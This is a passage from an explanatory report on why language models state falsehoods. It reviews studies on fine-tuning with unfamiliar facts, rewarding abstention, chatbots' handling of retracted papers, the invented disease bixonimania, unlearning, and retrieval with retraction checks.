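Miao and Kearns also tried repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. In one model this reduced hallucinations by about 40%, apparently because the model became overconfident about the repeated biographies and wrote fewer doubtful ones. The same repetition increased hallucinations in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots. Repeating the biographies at the start of training instead reduced hallucinations in those models by 8–10%.

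A direct test of the inference would use a large set of accurate biographies of invented people, some of whom appear once and others many times. Researchers would train models from scratch on the whole set, a random half, a random tenth, and a tenth chosen to favour people who appear often. They would train each model on the same total number of tokens and repeat each run with several random seeds. They would then ask all the models about the same people, including those whose pages they had removed, and count the false answers before and after identical fine-tuning. If the inference is right, the model trained on a random tenth should give clearly more false answers before fine-tuning than the one trained on a random half.

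### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning a model on accurate text to fill gaps in its knowledge can make it less accurate on facts it previously got right. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. They asked each question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on known facts, unknown facts or a mixture, always with correct answers.

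The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and its test accuracy fell as it learned them. It answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly after 5 to 10 passes through a set of only unknown facts, but 25.8% after 50 passes. On test questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training for 50 passes on facts the model already got right some of the time hardly reduced its accuracy.

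Stopping training early or removing the facts the model didn't already know avoided most of the loss in accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the questions about unknown facts and changing their answers to "I don't know". When half the training facts were unknown, a model fine-tuned the ordinary way with early stopping answered 43 of every 100 questions correctly and 57 incorrectly. With the changed answers, the model answered about 36 correctly and 22 incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 41.

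Training a model on facts it doesn't know can make it less accurate on facts it does know. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect in newer models, where accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 points. They also found evidence that it happens because new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. When they taught a model invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", it began to make mistakes about real cities. When the names were random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. An earlier explanation was that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for, but if that were the whole cause, the codes should have done similar damage.

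The explanation matters because interference is easier to prevent. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for drifting away from its own earlier predictions. It then lost about 2 points of accuracy on facts it already knew, instead of about 15, and still learned nearly as many new facts. A developer who wants to add recent medical guidelines by fine-tuning should probably use a method like this.

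Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied longer answers in *FLAME*. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write biographies of 500 people, with and without retrieved documents. On a separate test set, documents raised the share of supported claims from 39% to 55%. They then fine-tuned the model separately on each set of biographies and tested it without documents. The share of supported claims was 35.7% after fine-tuning on the biographies written with documents, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on those written without them.

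That gap is small for a test on 183 people. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer in each pair, produced a much larger gap. When the preferred answers were the biographies written with documents, the score fell to 23.5%, and the average biography contained 35 errors. When both answers came from the unaided model and an automatic fact-checker picked the better one, the score was 41.6%, with an average of 21 errors.

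They report that answers written by people cause the same problem in ordinary fine-tuning, because those answers often contain facts the model hasn't learned. They instead use human answers for tasks such as storytelling and the pretrained model's own answers for factual requests. Combined with preference training that rewarded factual accuracy, this raised the share of supported claims in a 70-billion-parameter model by 5.6 points over the standard method, without making the model worse at following instructions.

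### Verified text compared with familiar text

Results so far don't settle whether developers should check fine-tuning text against trusted documents. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman et al., 2025) compared this approach with selecting claims that the model itself seemed to treat as true. The comparison used three models with about 7 billion parameters each and covered biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms.

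1. They took Wikipedia text on each subject, or had the model write its own.
2. They split the text into single claims.
3. They kept some claims and discarded the rest. One filter kept claims that a checking program found support for in the Wikipedia article. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it processes a claim and predicts whether the claim is true.
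4. Another language model joined the remaining claims into new training text, with the same number of claims for each method. If no claims remained, the training text was a refusal to answer.
5. They fine-tuned the model and checked what it wrote about new people, plots or terms against Wikipedia.

The table shows the share of supported claims in the biographies.

| Fine-tuning text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
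|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Model's own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own text, selected by the probe | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

Training on the text selected by the probe gave the highest score for every model and subject, although that text was less accurate than the text checked against Wikipedia. It beat training on the checked text by 0.1 to 8 points, even though the scoring should have favoured the checked text because the same program did the checking and the scoring. Training on Wikipedia itself sometimes made results worse. For plots, it reduced Llama 2's share of supported claims from 47% to 26%.

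Newman and colleagues think familiarity explains the difference. A model can make a lucky guess that is true and supported by Wikipedia. Training on that claim encourages similar guesses, while the probe tends to remove the claim. Several results fit this explanation. Claims that only the probe accepted were usually shorter and less detailed than those that only the checker accepted. The probe's advantage was generally largest for rarely mentioned subjects, where a model has to guess most. Filtering the Wikipedia text with the probe also raised Mistral's score on biographies from 54.9% to 66.9%, even though the discarded claims were presumably true.

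Much of the improvement over the original models came from writing less. Mistral's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to 10 or 11, and it declined to write 29% of them. By a rough calculation, in each biography it did write, supported claims fell from 19 to 8 and unsupported claims fell from 44 to 2 or 3. Keeping claims at random produced a large part of this gain, so the fairest measure of the filters is how far they beat random selection.

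The method can't teach a model anything new. It also still needs trusted text, because Newman and colleagues trained the probe on claims they had labelled using Wikipedia. Their experiments cover only fine-tuning. During pretraining every fact is new at first, so unfamiliar facts are no reason to leave out a textbook.

### Rewarding a model for declining

Developers can also reduce guessing by changing the reward instead of the text. In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes several answers to each question and receives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals score highest. If it also contains a correct answer, that answer scores highest, so the model has little reason to decline questions it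 can usually get right. With a simpler reward that gives −1 to both refusals and wrong answers, the model soon stops declining.

The researchers trained on one set of questions and tested on four. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieval:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
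| Fine-tuning, with "I don't know" for questions it never got right | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Fine-tuning on only correct answers produced the most false answers, much as Gekhman and colleagues would predict. TruthRL removed about 61% of the original model's false answers and lost only about 1 correct answer per 100 questions. When the model could also read retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%.

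These fixed rewards encourage the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, which is too low a threshold for medical advice. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this objection and trains models to follow a confidence level stated in the prompt. It also describes RLCR, which trains a model to give a calibrated confidence score with each answer and leaves someone else to decide which answers to accept. *CalibraRL* (2026) applies abstention training to answers drawn from retrieved documents. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and describes the rewards and penalties in the prompt.

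No experiment has compared abstention training with a change of corpus on the same test. Training on papers and adding source labels had small or unreliable effects on TruthfulQA. Correcting the bushfire posts had a large effect, but on a single claim that the researchers had just taught the model. For ordinary factual questions, the evidence for rewarding abstention is much stronger, and this method doesn't require pretraining a new model.

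Abstention training should help less with copied falsehoods. A model that is 95% confident in a myth will still state it, unless the training includes a question about that myth. In the invented mix of 100 false answers, 30 are copied, 50 hallucinated and 20 outdated. If abstention training removes 60% of the hallucinated answers and nothing else, it removes 30 false answers, the same number as perfect curation. If the questions are instead about popular myths, and 70 of the false answers are copied and 20 hallucinated, abstention training removes only 12, while perfect curation could remove 70.

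## Checking a finished model for retracted findings, and trying to correct it

Even after abstention training, a model will state falsehoods to which it assigns high probability, so developers need to test the finished model for falsehoods copied from its training data. Retracted papers are useful for this because retraction records show which papers to ask about and when the journal withdrew them. They also come from sources that a curator would normally trust. The test is still needed after these papers are deleted from the corpus, because later papers that cite them can teach a model the same claims.

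### A checking procedure

1. Choose papers that journals retracted at least a year before the model's training cutoff. Leave out papers retracted only for plagiarism, duplicate publication or missing consent, because their findings may be sound. Include obscure papers as well as famous ones.
2. Turn each paper's main finding into one plain claim, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity". Look up whether later research supports or contradicts it.
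3. Prepare two kinds of control. For the first, take claims from sound papers on the same topics, including some by authors of the retracted papers. For the second, write plausible claims that no paper has made.
4. Ask the model whether each claim is true, without mentioning any paper. Repeat each question about ten times, always in a new conversation.
5. In separate conversations, give the title and authors of each paper and ask whether the journal has retracted it.
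6. Do all of this with web search switched off, then again with it on.
7. Have people grade the answers without knowing which claims come from retracted papers.

The questions about claims and papers need separate conversations because the word "retracted" warns the model that something may be wrong. Together, the two answers have four possible combinations:

| | Model reports the retraction | Model doesn't report it |
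|---|---|---|
| Model accepts the claim | It has learned of the retraction but doesn't apply it to the claim | It may have learned the claim, or may just find it plausible |
| Model doubts the claim or declines to answer | The result a developer wants | It may have learned contrary evidence, or may never have met the claim |

The invented claims help interpret the top right cell. If a model accepts 60% of the retracted claims and 20% of the invented ones, it has probably learned some of the retracted claims from its training text. If it accepts 60% of each, it may accept anything that sounds scientific.

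### ChatGPT and 217 well-known papers

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and had corrected or published warnings about most of the others. The researchers gave the model each paper's title and abstract, without access to web search, and asked it to assess the paper's quality. They repeated this 30 times per paper.

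None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. On a scale from 1 to 4, 73% of the papers averaged between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading"). The training cutoff explains little of this, because only eight of the papers were first seriously criticized after it.

The reports don't prove that the model had no information about the retractions, since nobody had asked about them. But the model did respond to a retraction notice when it was given one. For two other papers, the researchers accidentally submitted the notice instead of the abstract, and the average scores were 1.01 and 1.13.

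They also took 61 claims from the retracted papers, leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations, and asked the model ten times whether each claim was true.

| ChatGPT's answer | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True, or probably true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Controversial or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established, or not supported by research | 21.6% |
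| False | 1.1% |

About two-thirds of the answers were therefore favourable. The model rated 12 of the 61 claims true every time. It rated five others true at least once and unproven or untrue at least once, so two users could form opposite impressions of the same claim.

Some of the retracted claims may be true, but at least one is false. A journal retracted a paper in 2012 because its fossil of the "earliest known species of cheetah" was a forgery, but the model still accepted the claim. The model was more careful about public health. It doubted only five claims in all ten answers, and three of those were about Covid-19. Developers may have trained the model to be cautious on this subject, or the corpus may have contained many corrections.

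The test had no control claims, so it can't show how many of the favourable answers came from the retracted papers. A model trained on no text about lawns and bees might still give a favourable answer to one of the claims, that unmown lawns attract more pollinators.

### Three open models and 161 retractions

Thelwall later asked three open models directly about retractions, using the 161 papers from the same set that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models ran without web access and had training cutoffs at least nine months after that date. GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). These papers were famous, so the models would probably do worse on typical retracted papers.

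All three models named the same 14 papers. If each model had picked its papers independently of the others, the expected number would be

$$161 \times \frac{29}{161} \times \frac{25}{161} \times \frac{19}{161} \approx 0.5.$$

The likely reason is that the models trained on much of the same text and learned about the same few widely discussed retractions. They may also have based their answers on a paper's topic. All three could easily label a paper as retracted just because it promotes a disputed Covid-19 treatment.

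When a model correctly reported a retraction, the reason it gave was usually partly or completely wrong, which suggests that the models retained few details about the retractions. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, but the journal's stated reason was that the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

Thelwall also tested 34,070 sound papers from eight journals. Given only titles and abstracts, the models wrongly reported a retraction in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers, or 0.06%. Roughly half of the answers were missing or in the wrong format. Even a 0.06% error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones, because sound papers vastly outnumber retracted ones. If 200 of 100,000 papers were retracted, the models, at their average rates, would correctly flag about 30 of them and wrongly flag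 about 57 sound papers, so two-thirds of the flags would be false.

The sound papers were also easy controls, because most covered uncontroversial subjects such as agronomy and electronics. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* (2025) describes a test with harder ones. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications: 50 retracted papers by the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that journals had not retracted, and 32 by other people called J. Boldt.

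On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes, probably because the models associate retraction with Boldt's name more than with particular papers. When the researchers questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, some called papers "worth double-checking" instead of giving a clear answer.

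### Missing a retraction and believing a claim

A model's denial that a paper was retracted doesn't show that the model has learned the paper's claims. The models Thelwall tested often explained that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they apparently checked the prompt for a notice instead of recalling what they had learned.

A model may also correctly report that a journal retracted a paper, then give the paper's finding as fact when a user asks about the subject without naming the paper. The finding may appear in hundreds of training documents and the retraction in only a few.

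Asking a model to spot bad papers by their errors doesn't work either. Thelwall gave the same models the full text of papers from the eight journals and asked whether each contained clear errors in its methods. The models reported clear errors in 58% to nearly 100% of the papers, depending on the model and journal. In a check of 30 papers, some of the reported errors were wrong or trivial, and only two looked plausible.

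### Chatbots that can search the web

A chatbot with live search should do better, since most retraction notices are public. Weikuan Gu and colleagues (2025) ran an early test using 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Retraction Watch reports that chatbots used material from retracted papers in their answers.

Members of the same group then ran a larger test in *AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They wrote a question about the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. A typical question was which study had concluded that a certain treatment might help against a brain tumour.

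| Model | Used the retracted paper | Reported the retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 of 93 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1 of 93 | 0 | 82 |

Naming the retracted paper was correct because the question asked for a particular study. But ChatGPT named it without warning that it had been retracted in about 28 cases, and Grok did so in 37. DeepSeek used almost no retracted papers only because it found almost no real papers. When Yao and colleagues asked about 20 sound papers, DeepSeek identified none and gave made-up references in every answer. None of the models labelled a sound paper as retracted.

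A search tool should have made it easy to tell that these papers were retracted. The researchers had found them by looking for "retracted" or "retraction" in PubMed titles, so a search for the paper would often bring up one of those words. However, the researchers didn't separate answers that used a web search from answers given from memory. DeepSeek's many invented references suggest that it mostly answered from memory.

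A test by anaesthetists in Graz is closer to how researchers use these tools. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) chose the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. Thirteen of the 15 were medical. They asked the free version of each tool for an overview of each paper's topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted the paper, and why.

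| Tool | All five answers correct | Retracted paper in an overview without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools are sold for scientific research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of them search fixed databases whose owners don't regularly add new retractions. OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, covered only some of the papers. It did well on overviews but was poor at identifying retracted papers.

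The scoring was strict. A tool failed if it called a paper "heavily criticised" without stating that the journal had retracted it, and one wrong answer out of five was enough to lose the point for that paper. With only 15 papers, the differences between the leading tools could easily be due to chance. The answers date from mid-2025, so newer versions may do better.

None of these studies measured the effect of search directly by running the same model on the same papers with search on and off. The best available comparison is between the offline models Thelwall tested, which recognised 12% to 18% of the retractions, and ChatGPT-4o, which reported 49% in the stem cell test. Search probably accounts for some of that gap, but the models, papers and questions also differed. Even the best search tools often omitted the retraction warning.

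### Bixonimania, an invented disease

Live search can also introduce falsehoods that are not yet in any training corpus. Chris Stokel-Walker described an example in *Nature* in April 2026. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, a darkening of the skin around the eyes supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints about it.

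Anyone who read the preprints could tell they were fake. The team credited *Bixonimania* (2024) to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, who don't exist, and the lead author's full name translates as "lying loser". In the preprints, the team also thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and stated that the entire paper was made up, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* (2026), an interview with Osmanovic Thunström.

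The abstract of *Bixonimania* is more convincing. It describes a randomised trial with 50 participants, some of whom received 12 hours of blue light a day for four weeks. The only obvious clue is the wavelength, given as 500–700 nanometres, which is green to red light. A search tool or corpus that used only abstracts would leave out the jokes and the confession.

Chatbots were soon describing the disease as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were replies to questions that named the disease, and others were replies to questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström asked about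 symptoms herself, the chatbots first suggested ordinary causes such as allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out.

Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a model can be trained on a false page. That could explain answers from later models, but almost certainly not the first answers, which chatbots gave in April 2024. The earliest blog post appeared in mid-March of that year and the second preprint in May. Developers need months to collect a corpus, train a model and release it.

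Gemini's mention of blue light matches the posts, so it probably came from live search. Copilot's remark, as quoted, includes no detail from the posts. When a question contains an unfamiliar disease name, a model may hallucinate an answer as if the disease existed. Asking about several other made-up diseases that nobody had written about would have shown how often this happens.

After the *Nature* article, several chatbots began giving corrected answers. The speed of the change also suggests that they were relying on search, although developers can block a particular false claim without retraining a model. To find out whether a newer model learned about bixonimania in training, a developer would have to switch search off and compare the model's answers about bixonimania with its answers about invented diseases that have never been published.

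The disease also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. The paper called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström says this citation made the chatbots treat the disease as better established, but she gives no measurements.

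The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article in March 2026, and the preprint server withdrew the second preprint in April. A corpus builder who accepted only peer-reviewed journals would have excluded the blog posts and preprints but included the *Cureus* article. Checking retraction records wouldn't have caught the article during the 16 months before it was retracted.

### Removing a claim after training

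Once a model has learned a false claim, a developer can try to remove it by further training, which researchers call unlearning. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested unlearning on claims from scientific papers, including 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. The papers came from Dolma, a public corpus used to train the OLMo models. Journals retracted the 91 papers after 2024, too late for Dolma to include the retraction notices.

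For each claim, a language model wrote up to eight questions in four formats, such as multiple choice and true-or-false. The researchers kept the questions that OLMo 3 could answer and divided them into two sets. They trained OLMo 3 to forget the answers in one set, then tested it on the other. If it had forgotten the claim itself, it should do badly on both sets.

In a method called gradient difference, each training step changes the model's parameters $\theta$ as follows:

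$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, w_f \nabla L_{\text{forget}} - \eta\, w_r \nabla L_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $w_f$ and $w_r$ weight its two parts. Each step raises the loss on answers the model should forget and lowers it on answers it should keep. A second method, negative preference optimisation, penalises the model for giving the unwanted answers as much probability as it originally did. The version in the table also trains on answers to keep.

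The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after training, for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model, method and set used | Questions used | Other questions about the same claims | Questions about earlier papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, gradient difference, first set | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 | 87 → 86 | 59 → 59 |
| OLMo 3, gradient difference, second set | 85 → 44 | 88 → 55 | 87 → 68 | 59 → 56 |
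| Llama 3, gradient difference, first set | 85 → 68 | 76 → 75 | 84 → 85 | 65 → 65 |
| Llama 3, negative preference, first set | 85 → 33 | 76 → 13 | 84 → 66 | 65 → 51 |

In the first row, OLMo lost many of the answers it was trained to forget but could still answer most of the other questions about the same claims. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular answers and leave the underlying claim in place.

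The result in the second row is less clear. Training on the second set also cut the score on the first from 88% to 55%, but it damaged the model's answers about earlier papers it was supposed to remember. Some of the fall may come from a change in wording, because a measure that credits partial matches fell much less, from 95% to 83%.

Llama's 13% in the last row is too low to be explained by forgetting alone. Many of the questions offer only two to four options, so a model never trained on the claims should get roughly a third right by guessing. Llama may have learned to avoid the right option or to give malformed answers, and its 14-point fall on MMLU suggests wider damage.

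A model can avoid the original answer without correcting it. If a true-or-false question states a retracted claim, the test scores "false" as successful forgetting, even though the claim may still be true. A better answer would be that a journal withdrew the study and the question is still open, but the test gives no credit for that answer.

It is also unclear how much of the original score came from memory of these papers. OLMo gave the answers from Dolma papers a much lower average loss than answers from papers published in 2025 (0.24 against 3.88). The researchers take this as evidence that the model had seen the papers. But they had already selected questions that OLMo answered well, which would lower the loss even if the model had never seen the papers. The results for small models also may not apply to much larger ones.

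### Retraining, removal and retraction checks

Retraining is the most thorough remedy in principle, but the developer would first have to remove the retracted papers, and the passages that repeat their claims, from the training data. Retraining for this alone would also cost too much, so in practice the removal has to wait for the next model, and journals will have retracted more papers by then.

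Removal after training is much cheaper, but the results so far don't justify relying on it. It might still be useful for a single dangerous claim, such as a false drug dose. The developer would need to test the model with many differently worded questions about the claim, and also test its knowledge of related subjects.

Retrieval with a retraction check leaves the model unchanged and controls what it reads:

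1. The system searches for documents relevant to the user's question.
2. It looks up each paper's DOI in a current copy of the retraction records.
3. It drops retracted papers or puts a clear warning at the top of their text.
4. The model answers from the remaining documents and cites them.
5. The system looks up every citation in the answer, in case the model has added a retracted paper from memory.

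Labenbacher and colleagues recommend such checks. They suggest that research tools exclude retracted papers by default or label them clearly, and that general chatbots keep them but add a warning, since someone may have a good reason to ask about one.

Some accidental evidence suggests that warnings work. ChatGPT marked down the two papers for which it saw retraction notices, and Thelwall's set of sound papers turned out to include three with "RETRACTED:" in the title. Given the full text of those three, the three models recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. The sample is small, but the rate is much higher than the 12% to 18% for famous retracted papers without a label.

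A DOI check misses a review that pooled data from a retracted trial, because the review has its own DOI and usually no warning. The system could also check each document's reference list, but this would produce far too many warnings, because in VITALITY only about one review had pooled a retracted trial's data for every 100 citations of the trials. A list of reviews that researchers have found seriously distorted would be more useful.

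The check also can't catch a paper before its journal retracts it, as with the *Cureus* article, and it can't catch a claim that the model states from memory without a citation. Requiring a source for every factual claim would expose some of the uncited claims.

| Remedy | Direct evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without retracted papers and text that repeats their claims | None for retracted claims | Hard to find the repeated claims; must wait for the next model |
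| Removal after training | OLMo's exact answers fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used, but only from 85% to 78% on others | Often leaves the claim in place or damages other knowledge |
| Retrieval with a retraction check | Three models noticed a label in 8 of 9 cases; no test of a complete system | Misses repeated claims, unretracted papers and uncited statements from memory |

The retraction check is the best place for a developer with a finished model to start. It takes few resources, it can cover a new retraction as soon as it appears in the records, and a mistake in it doesn't damage the model. To find out how much it helps, the developer could repeat the checking procedure on the same model and claims, first with ordinary search and then with checked search.
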